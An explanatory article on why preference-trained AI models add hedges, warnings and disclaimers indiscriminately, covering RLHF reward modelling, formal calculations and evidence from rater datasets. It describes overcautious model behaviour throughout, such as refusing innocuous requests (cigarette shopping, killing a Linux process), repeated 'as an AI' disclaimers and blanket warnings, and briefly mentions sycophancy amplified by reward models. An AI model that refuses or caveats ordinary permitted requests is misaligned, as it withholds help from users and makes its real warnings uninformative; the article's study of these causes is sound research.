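# Asymmetric penalties in preference data and indiscriminate hedging by AI models

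## Caveats, preference training and the origin of the hypothesis

A caveat is a qualification that an AI model adds to an answer, such as a remark that the answer may be wrong or that acting on it may be dangerous. Some caveats are useful, but models also add them to answers that are neither doubtful nor risky. One explanation is the way companies train the models. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers adjust it using judgments, made by people or other models, about which of two answers is better. Suppose the judges penalize an answer heavily for omitting a necessary caveat but only lightly for including an unnecessary one. A model trained on their judgments would then do best by adding the same caveats to every answer, whether safe or dangerous.

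The hypothesis involves a chain of causes, and the published evidence on it is mixed, partly because researchers use words like "hedging" for several different behaviours.

### Hedges, warnings, disclaimers and refusals

When someone asks how to disinfect a kitchen counter with bleach, a model might add a hedge, a warning or a disclaimer to its answer, or it might refuse. A hedge is wording that signals doubt about a claim or avoids committing to one answer, such as "it's hard to give a general rule here". A warning is a statement that acting on the answer could cause harm, such as "never mix bleach with ammonia". A disclaimer is about the speaker's standing, such as "I am an AI, not a safety expert". A refusal, such as "I can't help with household chemicals", replaces the answer.

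An answer may need a caveat because it is uncertain or because acting on it is risky, and either can be true without the other. An answer about diluting bleach needs no hedge about the ratio, which is printed on the label, but it should warn that mixing bleach with ammonia produces toxic gas. An answer about who will win next year's election needs a hedge but no safety warning. A caveat is missing when uncertainty or risk warranted one and the answer has none, and superfluous when the answer includes one that neither warranted. An answer that hedges about the dilution ratio and omits the ammonia warning has both faults.

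The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows how two versions of GPT-4 responded to a prompt asking where to find cheap cigarettes. The early version said it was an AI model developed by OpenAI, refused to help, and warned about smoking. The later version, which OpenAI presented as the improvement, listed four ways to buy cheaply, including duty-free shops. It gave three warnings instead of one, saying at the start and again at the end that smoking is harmful and adding a note about the legal risks of ordering online.

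The same separation appears in larger samples. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, put 17 prompts about each of 400 books to six models. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in American schools and libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 responses were refusals, so refusal rates were almost identical for the two groups. Warning language, however, was 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books, and hesitant, conditional phrasing was 2 to 5 points more common. GPT-4o relied on conditional hedging, while Claude, Gemini and Grok warned directly. Yu and colleagues found warnings by searching for phrases such as "mature content", which can also appear in a plain description of a novel, so some of the gap may not reflect caution.

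In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models did not comply in 77% of cases, and none of those refusals contained a hedge, which the paper defines narrowly as a phrase that makes the refusal itself less definite. Li and colleagues classified responses by what they delivered, so a response that declared a refusal and then gave the information counted as compliance. *Jagged Judges* (2026) defines hedging much more broadly, to include opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats about a position. It scores compliance separately, and caveats and warnings do not affect that score. The hedging percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

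### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce answers that raters, or a model standing in for them, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT models.

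The process begins with a prompt and two or more answers to it, usually from the model being trained. A rater reads the answers and picks the better one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between six and 36 pairwise choices per prompt. The resulting preference data show which answer in each pair won, but not why. If a rater picks a correct answer that begins with "it is difficult to say", the record is the same whether the rater picked it for being correct or for the hedge.

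Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so the developers build a second model, called the reward model, to substitute for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The developers fit it to the raters' recorded choices so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, and the gap between two scores represents the odds that a rater would prefer the first answer.

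Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward models to rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The choices were noisy, since raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time and most comparisons were judged by a single rater. Such noise tends to average out over many choices, but a consistent preference for or against some type of wording does not. To check how far reward models depended on particular raters, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unfamiliar raters' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they were trained on, so most of what they had learned was shared across raters.

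In the last step, the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer without a person needing to read it, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model is an approximation and hard training against it exposes its errors. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the score a proxy for what users want and describes how it can keep rising after the model's usefulness has started to fall. In this way, a modest preference among raters could become a strong tendency in the model.

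The hypothesis also tends to leave out an earlier stage of training. Before any ranking, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers, mostly written by its contractors, to about 13,000 prompts. The model would have picked up any caveats in those answers without a rater preferring them.

### The cannonball and the pumpkin

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model still made some simple mistakes, and that it could "overly hedge", for example. Given an easy question, it would sometimes reply that there was no one answer and offer several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear.

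Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT's answer began with a statement that there was no way to predict this accurately. It then listed the size, weight and density of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin, the speed and the distance, and gave a range of likely outcomes from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode completely.

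GPT-3's answer to the same question was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and the cannonball would bounce off it, though Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had no prompt to put it into question-answering mode. A sensible rater comparing the two answers would pick the hedged one, and the preference data would then include a win for an answer full of hedges. Hedging can therefore be rewarded even if no one likes it, because the alternatives are worse.

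Ouyang and colleagues instead suspected that the hedging arose "partly because we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", meaning a readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Raters who followed this instruction may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned this preference.

Ouyang and colleagues drew this suspicion from examples, using prompts they chose by hand to illustrate the fault. Their raters scored each answer's overall quality and recorded eleven other properties, including invented facts, harmful advice and moral judgments, but not hedging. The paper therefore does not report how often InstructGPT hedged, or compare raters who had the instruction with raters who did not.

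The excerpt from the rater instructions in the paper doesn't settle the matter either. It comes from the final evaluations, for which OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas for the training data it had told them to put helpfulness first. The excerpt contains nothing about epistemic humility, and in one place it even discourages hedging: if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise rather than say "It's not totally clear."

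Ouyang and colleagues proposed adversarial data collection, which they believed could dramatically reduce the problem, but they reported no trial of it. In this method, people search for prompts that make the model fail, label the failures and add them to the training data. For hedging, that would mean collecting easy questions on which the model hedges and ranking the direct answer first.

Whose preference the model learned matters for any attempt to fix the hedging. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment, raters who provide independent evidence, and raters who have their own authority as representatives of the public. If InstructGPT's raters were extending OpenAI's judgment, the hedging began with OpenAI's instruction and a better instruction might remove it, but if they were expressing their own taste, new instructions might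 change little.

OpenAI came back to the problem twice in the following year or so, with a different explanation each time. In the launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) admitted that the model kept restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed over-optimisation, which Lambert describes, and its trainers' preference for longer answers that look more comprehensive. On this explanation, disclaimers can spread because they add length, even if no rater wanted them. OpenAI explained refusals separately in the same post, saying that training the model to be more cautious caused it to decline questions it could answer correctly.

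The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that underspecified instructions to raters can lead to a model "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging". Instructions that leave caution undefined are a different problem from instructions that ask for humility. OpenAI's remedy included classifiers that graded answers against a written rubric and rewarded the model for not refusing safe requests. The sample rubric in the report sorts answers into good refusals, bad refusals, disallowed content and safe answers. A reply about cigarettes with three warnings would count as a safe answer, so this rubric could reduce refusals without reducing unnecessary warnings.

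Lambert also emphasizes instructions when he discusses early chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. He thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method for these refusals, and points instead to the developers' data guidelines and the settings in which they deployed the models.

### Four separable claims

The hypothesis goes further than anything Ouyang and colleagues wrote. They suspected that raters rewarded hedges. The hypothesis concerns a difference between two penalties, and it covers warnings and disclaimers as well. It consists of four claims:

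1. Raters, whether people or AI models, punish a missing caveat more than a superfluous one.
2. Reward models that developers fit to these choices learn the same imbalance.
3. Language models that train against such reward models add caveats to answers of every kind, warranted or not.
4. Readers then learn little from a caveat about whether an answer is risky or doubtful.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Models might add caveats everywhere because they imitated caveats in example answers, or because raters prefer longer answers, in which case the third claim would be true and the first false. Raters might also have the bias the first claim describes, while other training data cancels out its effect on the finished model.

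The first claim also has a direct rival in *The Polite Liar* (2025), which argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty and reward confident ones, so training pushes models towards assertion. The paper argues this from incentives and does not measure what raters chose. Lambert also counts wordy, confident-sounding answers among the typical products of over-optimisation. The two views may conflict less than they appear to, because the rival view is about hedges, and a rater who dislikes "I'm not sure" may still want the warning about ammonia. This has to be settled for each type of caveat by looking at what raters actually choose, on which there is now a fair amount of data.

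Testing the fourth claim requires comparing two rates, because the number of caveats alone doesn't show whether they appear where they are warranted. The hit rate is the share of cases warranting a caveat that receive one, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases not warranting one that receive it anyway. A model that puts warnings on 90% of dangerous questions and 85% of harmless ones misses few dangers, but its warnings barely help a reader tell the two apart. A caveat is discriminative when it appears much more often where it is warranted than where it is not. The wording of a question can considerably affect how discriminative caveats are. When Yu and colleagues asked for the most controversial or explicit scenes in a book, cautionary language was slightly more common for books with no recorded challenge than for challenged ones.

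## How unequal penalties can produce a caveat on every answer

Deciding whether to add a caveat means weighing two possible mistakes. Let M be the penalty for a missing caveat, S the penalty for a superfluous one, and p the probability that the answer needs a caveat. Leaving the caveat out costs p × M on average, because the penalty applies only if the answer needed one. Adding it costs (1 − p) × S on average. Adding the caveat is therefore the cheaper choice when

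p × M > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (M + S).

With equal penalties, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty for a missing caveat is nine times the penalty for a superfluous one (M = 9, S = 1), the threshold drops to 10%, and adding a caveat lowers the expected penalty even when there is an 85% chance that the answer doesn't need it. A low threshold can be sensible. Someone who sees a 15% chance that a reader will mix bleach with ammonia should warn about the toxic gas. Developers can also build the threshold into a scoring rule by telling a model the penalties in advance.

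*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) includes a theorem on how to change the mix of training examples so that an ordinary learning method makes the right decisions when different errors carry different penalties. Under this theorem, penalising a missing caveat nine times as heavily as an unnecessary one is equivalent to counting every prompt that needs a caveat nine times. If 30% of the prompts need one, this raises their share of the total weight to 79%. A developer who collects an unusually large number of dangerous prompts could therefore push a model towards caveats even if the raters penalised both errors equally. The equivalence holds for an ideal learner, but Elkan argues that changing the mix has little effect on some standard methods.

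### Why unequal penalties are not enough

If a judge can always tell whether an answer needs a caveat, p is either 0 or 1, so thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% all lead to the same decisions. Such a judge could consider a missing caveat a thousand times worse than an unnecessary one and still never add an unnecessary one.

Unequal penalties matter when the judge is unsure. Suppose a judge can sort 1,000 prompts into three groups but can't see any further differences within a group:

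| Chance that a prompt in the group needs a caveat | Prompts | Prompts that need one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 |
| 15% | 300 | 45 |
| 90% | 200 | 180 |

With equal penalties, the judge adds caveats only in the 90% group. These cover 180 of the 235 prompts that need one, a hit rate of 77%, and 20 of the 765 that don't, a false-alarm rate of 3%. With penalties of nine to one, the judge also adds caveats in the 15% group, which raises the hit rate to 96% and the false-alarm rate to 36%. Unnecessary caveats now outnumber useful ones, 275 to 225, but the caveats still separate the two kinds of prompt fairly well.

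With these penalties, every answer gets a caveat only if the judge can't pick out any group of prompts in which the chance of needing one is 10% or less. The simplest case is a judge who can't tell the prompts apart at all. Then p for every prompt is the overall share that need a caveat, and the policy with the lowest total penalty is to add a caveat always or never. If that share is 30%, always adding one gives a total penalty of 70 per 100 prompts, and never adding one gives 270. The hypothesis therefore requires both unequal penalties and some failure to distinguish the cases.

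This failure could begin with the raters. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) points out that raters cannot give informative feedback without all the relevant information, and that a lack of time or attention can have the same effect. For example, a rater judging an answer about painkiller doses doesn't know whether the person asking has liver disease. But even if every rater judged every case correctly, the reward model could still fail to distinguish answers that need a caveat from those that don't.

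### What a reward model learns when it ignores context

The usual way to turn raters' choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

Take pairs of answers that are identical except that one has a caveat, and imagine a reward model that ignores context, so that the caveat changes the score by the same amount, b, on every prompt. If raters prefer the version with the caveat in a share q of all the pairs, training minimises the loss

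−q ln P − (1 − q) ln(1 − P), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b)).

The slope of this loss with respect to b is P − q, so the loss is lowest when the predicted preference P equals the observed preference q. That gives b = ln(q / (1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the caveat.

Now suppose that 30% of prompts need a caveat, and that on those prompts raters prefer the version with one 95% of the time. On the other 70%, they prefer it 45% of the time. These rates are invented. The pooled preference is 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 45% = 60%, and b is ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. The reward model therefore gives a bonus for a caveat on every prompt, even though raters slightly prefer answers without one on 70% of prompts.

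In the example, raters' preference for the caveat is 45 percentage points above an even split on prompts that need one and 5 points below on the others, the same nine-to-one imbalance as before. The bonus for a caveat is positive whenever the share of prompts that need one exceeds 5 / (45 + 5), which is again 10%. So a reward model that ignores context follows the same threshold rule, but with these margins instead of the penalties and the overall share of prompts that need a caveat instead of a judgment about each prompt.

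The share of prompts that need a caveat is measured in the training data, which may not resemble what users ask. If 60% of the training prompts needed a caveat, the same raters would prefer the answer with a caveat in 75% of all comparisons. If only 5% did, they would prefer it in 47.5%, and the bonus for caveats would become a small penalty.

A reward model that used the context would learn two values of b instead of one. It would add ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94, for a caveat on prompts that need one and subtract about 0.20 on the others. To do this, it has to learn how the value of a caveat changes from prompt to prompt, not just score some prompts higher than others overall. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) explains that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves every comparison between them unchanged, and that Bradley-Terry training places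 no constraint on that constant. A reward model could therefore give low scores to every answer about bleach and still give a caveat the same value on every prompt.

### From a small bonus to a caveat on nearly every answer

A bonus of 0.41 corresponds to a mild preference, six choices in ten. The next stage of training can greatly amplify it. The standard objective is to maximise

average score − β × KL,

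where KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift from the starting model. The number β sets how much this drift costs, so a smaller β allows harder training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the exact solution for an ideal learner that can set the probability of each answer freely. In the notation used here, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

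its old probability × exp(score / β).

For two answers that differ only in a caveat, dividing one probability by the other cancels everything they share. What remains is a simple rule: training multiplies the odds of a caveat by exp(b / β). (Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse of the quantity here, so in their formulas a larger β means harder training.)

If the starting model adds caveats to 20% of its answers, the odds of a caveat are 0.25. With b = 0.41 and β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 58. The new odds are about 14.4 to 1, so the model adds caveats to 94% of its answers. Because the reward model ignores context, the rate is the same whether or not the prompt needs a caveat.

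If the reward model used the context, the same training would cut the caveat rate to about 3% on prompts that didn't need a caveat and raise it to almost 100% on prompts that did. The raters' choices are the same whether or not the reward model uses context. If the pooled preference for caveats were 40% instead, a reward model that ignored context would penalise caveats everywhere, and the rate would fall from 20% to 0.4%. This could happen even if raters still preferred a caveat 95% of the time on prompts that needed one, provided they preferred it only about 16% of the time on the rest. Ignoring context can therefore produce a model that adds caveats to every answer or to almost none, depending on whether the pooled preference is above or below 50%.

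The table gives the caveat rate after training for several values of β, starting from 20% each time. The last two columns use the original rates of 95% and 45%.

| β | Context ignored, pooled preference 60% | Context ignored, pooled preference 40% | Context used, caveat not needed | Context used, caveat needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 17% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% | 14% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 3% | 8% | over 99.9% |
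| 0.1 | 94% | 0.4% | 3% | over 99.9% |

The result also depends on the starting rate. If the model began with caveats on 0.1% of its answers, the same 58-fold increase in the odds would bring it only to about 5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if the starting model always or never gives a certain answer, this kind of training changes nothing, whatever the raters prefer. More generally, the trained model's caveat rate need not match the raters' preferences. In the example, raters prefer a caveat 60% of the time, but the trained model adds one 60% of the time only when β is about 0.23.

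Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general version of this result for any property an answer either has or lacks, and apply it to answers that agree with a user's false belief. To test the prediction, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others.

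The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but it tested a property other than caveats and selected among finished answers instead of training a model. It doesn't show that the size of the effect follows the formula. Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data and a perfect learning algorithm, neither of which exists in practice. They also show that when training optimizes strongly for reward, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh the average and reverse the effect. The calculation for caveats avoids this problem only because it assumes that a caveat always adds the same amount to the score and changes nothing else about the answer.

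### How far reward models ignore context

No real reward model ignores context completely, but there is evidence that some use it less than they should. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why training allows this. Most pairs of answers appear in the data only once, with one prompt, so a reward model can reduce its training loss by scoring the preferred answer further above the other without considering the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues tested a public reward model by taking pairs from two of its training datasets and replacing each prompt with others drawn at random. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values.

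Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also argue in *RRM* that standard training has trouble separating preferences that depend on the prompt from features that are favored regardless of the prompt, such as length and format. A stock disclaimer could well be such a feature, though they don't discuss caveats.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on worked solutions to mathematics problems with the questions removed. When one reward model picked the best of four solutions, removing the question lowered average accuracy over four sets of problems only from 66.2% to 65.3%. Changing the numbers in the question disturbed the scores much more, so the reward models did use the question when it was present. However, these models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect solutions, and may behave differently from ones trained on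 raters' preferences.

A reward model that neglects the prompt can still get some context from the answer. For example, it could learn to reward warnings more in answers that mention cleaning with bleach, without using the question. The prompt matters most when similar answers need different caveats, such as when one person asks about a normal dose of a drug and another says they have already taken three doses.

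*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) offers some contrary evidence. Models given extra context, such as the criterion to judge by or a description of the situation, generally predicted more accurately which answer was better. Larger models tended to benefit more, though the paper still found significant room for improvement. It tested whether models can use context that someone spells out, which is easier than inferring that a question is dangerous.

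A reward model that only partly ignores context can still increase unnecessary caveats, even when raters lean against them. In the example, suppose the model's adjustment for a caveat is halfway between what it would learn by ignoring context and what it would learn by using it. On prompts that don't need a caveat, this gives a bonus of about 0.10 instead of a penalty of 0.20. At β = 0.1, the caveat rate on those prompts rises from 20% to 41%. The rate on prompts that need a caveat approaches 100%, so caveats still help distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

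### What pooling does to strong preferences

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, developed a general theory of what reward models learn when they lack information that affected the raters. They call this information hidden context, and it can include the rater's identity, the instruction the rater was following, or a passing mood. The reward model receives the prompt, so the danger in a question is not strictly hidden, but a reward model that fails to use that information is in much the same position as one that never received it.

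Their main theorem is that a Bradley-Terry reward model, given unlimited data and free to assign any score, ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is an answer's average win rate against randomly chosen alternatives. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that starts from the fact that, at the best fit, the average win rate the model predicts for each answer must equal the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

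A win rate counts how often an answer wins, regardless of how much was at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. A minority need that information badly. Pooled comparisons therefore favour leaving it out, although including it would do more good overall.

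A warning that is vital to a few readers and clutter to the rest resembles the Pell Grant example, which is a problem for the hypothesis. Suppose again that the penalties are nine to one and 30% of prompts need a caveat, and that raters always choose the answer with the lower penalty. They then prefer the caveat on only the 30% of prompts that need it. A reward model that ignores context learns from these pooled choices to score caveats lower, even though never adding one incurs almost four times the total penalty of always adding one. A larger penalty for missing caveats wouldn't change this, because raters already choose the caveat every time it is needed.

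The imbalance shows up in the data only if raters' choices are noisy, and noisier when less is at stake. Suppose the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the penalties as differences in score, and 30% of questions need a caveat. If the penalty is 9 for a missing caveat and 1 for a superfluous one, raters prefer the caveat almost always when it is needed and 27% of the time when it isn't, or 49% of the time overall. If the penalties are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is the same but the choices are noisier, so the rates become 71% and 47.5%, or 55% overall. The first set of raters therefore produces a small penalty for caveats, and the second a small bonus. A reward model is pushed towards adding caveats everywhere when raters barely mind superfluous ones, and a stronger dislike of missing caveats can't substitute for that indifference.

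Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, however many there are. They show that the reward model ranks answers correctly by average benefit if the hidden context shifts each answer's value by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution. That condition fails when a caveat matters greatly in some situations and hardly at all in others.

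How developers clean the data can also change the outcome. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the original example, this would turn 95% into 100% and 45% into 0%, lowering the pooled preference from 60% to 30% and reversing the effect on caveats. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, so a majority vote could not have removed the noise from them.

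Pooling can also favour caveats even when the reward model takes the prompt into account. Halpern and colleagues observe that the Borda count tends to reward compromises that few people strongly reject. Suppose that, for one question, 55% of raters prefer a direct answer to one with a caveat, and prefer either to a refusal. The other 45% put the caveated answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer last. The direct answer beats the caveated answer 55% of the time. But its average win rate against the two alternatives is also 55%, while the caveated answer's is 72.5%, because everyone prefers it to a refusal. The reward model therefore gives the caveated answer the highest score, although most raters prefer the direct one. Keeping only the majority choice in each comparison would put the direct answer first.

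Real preference data mix different standards. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and honest and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score, and calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. They didn't analyze caveats separately. A warning could help an answer win under one standard and lose under the other, and the combined data don't record which standard the rater used.

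### How much a caveat tells the reader

If the hypothesis is right, readers end up learning little from caveats, and this loss can be measured. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers, of which 100 are risky. The selective model adds caveats to 90 of the risky answers and 90 of the safe ones. The indiscriminate model adds them to all 100 risky answers and 855 of the safe ones.

| | Selective model | Indiscriminate model |
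|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 95% |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 50% | 10.5% |
| Information per answer | 0.21 bits | 0.007 bits |

Before seeing whether an answer has a warning, a reader knows only that it has a 10% chance of being risky. A warning from the selective model raises that chance to 50%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1%. A warning from the indiscriminate model raises it only to 10.5%. The absence of a warning from that model would be very informative, since none of its 45 unmarked answers is risky, but a reader would rarely see an unmarked answer.

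The last row combines these changes into one number. Uncertainty about whether something is risky, when the chance is p, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At 10% it is 0.469 bits. With the selective model, a reader faces one full bit of uncertainty on the 18% of answers that have a warning and about 0.095 bits on the other 82%, an average of 0.258. The warnings have removed the difference, 0.211 bits. With the indiscriminate model the average remaining uncertainty is 0.462 bits, so its warnings have removed only 0.007, about a thirtieth as much. A model that added warnings to 94% of risky answers and 94% of safe ones, like the one in the training example, would remove none.

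The share of warnings that are correct can be misleading on its own because it depends on how common risks are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were risky, a model with the selective model's hit and false-alarm rates would give 9 correct warnings and 99 unnecessary ones. Only 8% of its warnings would be correct, a smaller share than for the indiscriminate model above, but an answer with a warning would still be about eight times as likely to be risky as the average answer. Comparing the hit rate with the false-alarm rate avoids this problem.

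These figures show only whether an answer includes a warning. A warning such as "Never mix bleach with ammonia" names the danger, so it can teach a reader something even if the model adds it to every answer about cleaning. A stock phrase such as "please be careful" names no danger, so its value depends entirely on when it appears.

With penalties of nine to one, the selective model, if available, is still a better choice than the indiscriminate one. Its 10 missing warnings and 90 unnecessary ones add up to a penalty of 180, while the indiscriminate model's 855 unnecessary warnings add up to 855. The indiscriminate model would have the lower total only if a missing warning were more than 76.5 times as bad as an unnecessary one.

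## What human raters reward and punish

The worked example above used invented rates for how often raters prefer a caveat. Public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of real choices, and researchers have searched them for hedges, disclaimers and refusals. Raters tend to reject all three, although on some questions they prefer an uncertain answer to a definite one. The best evidence that raters reward caution comes from safety data and from the instructions developers give raters.

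### Hedges in four preference datasets

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated why chat models rarely admit doubt. They examined four datasets used to train a public reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one comparing answers to research questions and the other comparing summaries. The others were Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, whose name suggests that not all of its choices came from people. In each dataset, they marked texts that contained a "weakener", such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe", or a "strengthener", such as "I'm 100% certain".

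Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, a statistically significant but very small difference. Because every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, these percentages imply that raters chose a text with a weakener about 47% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues compared texts head to head, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. That puts the hedged text's win rate at about 45.5% if the gap is nine percentage points, or about 47.6% if it is nine percent fewer wins.

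Even a slight preference against hedging can still matter after training. Suppose a reward model learned this preference exactly and applied it to every prompt, and the developers used the same β as in the earlier example (0.1). A model that initially hedged in 20% of its answers would end up hedging in 4% to 9% of them. On these figures, preference training should make hedges rarer, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

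Raters didn't favour confident wording either. Strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, and plain texts beat emphatic ones by the same 9%. Raters liked plain statements best. These data therefore support only half of the rival view that raters punish doubt and reward confidence, unless a plain statement counts as confident.

The counts don't show whether the hedges were warranted. Raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong. In another part of the same study, models' answers with weakeners were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with strengtheners. A word search also counts doubts that aren't the model's own. For example, a good summary of an unsure person's dilemma may contain "not sure".

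### Which differences between answers predict the choice

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that first finds how answers differ and then checks which differences predict raters' choices. Researchers therefore don't have to suspect in advance that a feature matters, as they do when they count hedging words.

The method converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to reconstruct these differences from a set of 32 features, using about four per pair. A language model then writes a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the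 feature's values. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

Controlling for length matters here because OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers partly to trainers' preference for longer answers. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so their results mostly concern advice, opinions and conversation, where "it depends" is often a reasonable reply.

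The analysis covers seven datasets. LMArena collects votes from visitors to a public website who compare two models' answers. PRISM's participants talked with models about contested subjects such as abortion and religion. The Reddit data use upvotes on people's comments. In Community Alignment, raters choose among four answers that one model wrote to reflect different values. The table shows the results most closely related to caveats and refusals, as percentage-point changes in win rate.

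| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
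| PRISM | Doesn't mention being an AI | +8 | 15% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing, including disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Says it is an AI without experiences or opinions | −3 | 10% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
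| Reddit | Gives cautionary and corrective advice | 0 | 11% |

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. On LMArena, for example, only 7 of the 22 features had a statistically significant relationship with the votes.

In the PRISM results, how participants rated uncertainty depended on the alternative. Responses lost 10 points for expressing uncertainty instead of answering, but definitive opinions lost 8 points against uncertainty or neutrality, and refusing to take any position lost 14. Participants liked responses that gave substantive information about abortion (+11) and kept a neutral, formal tone (+9). Reddit users, by contrast, rewarded definitive answers. People probably want a recommendation when they ask strangers which tent to buy, but they may not want a chatbot's verdict on abortion. A reward model that learned a single value for hedging from both datasets would be wrong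 about one of them.

The descriptions differ between datasets, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had a language model apply the same twelve descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. The effects still differed greatly in size, and some changed direction. For instance, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

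The results for disclaimers are more consistent. In PRISM, responses that didn't mention being an AI gained 8 points, and those that avoided the phrase "As an AI" gained 5. Both effects are for responses of equal length, so they fit OpenAI's explanation and don't support the idea that raters wanted the disclaimers themselves.

There is much less evidence on warnings. The closest feature, Reddit's "cautionary and corrective advice", had no effect, but it combines warnings with corrections. Community Alignment raters favoured "traditional, cautious choices" by 17 points, but that feature describes what an answer recommends, and an answer can recommend a cautious option without warning about anything.

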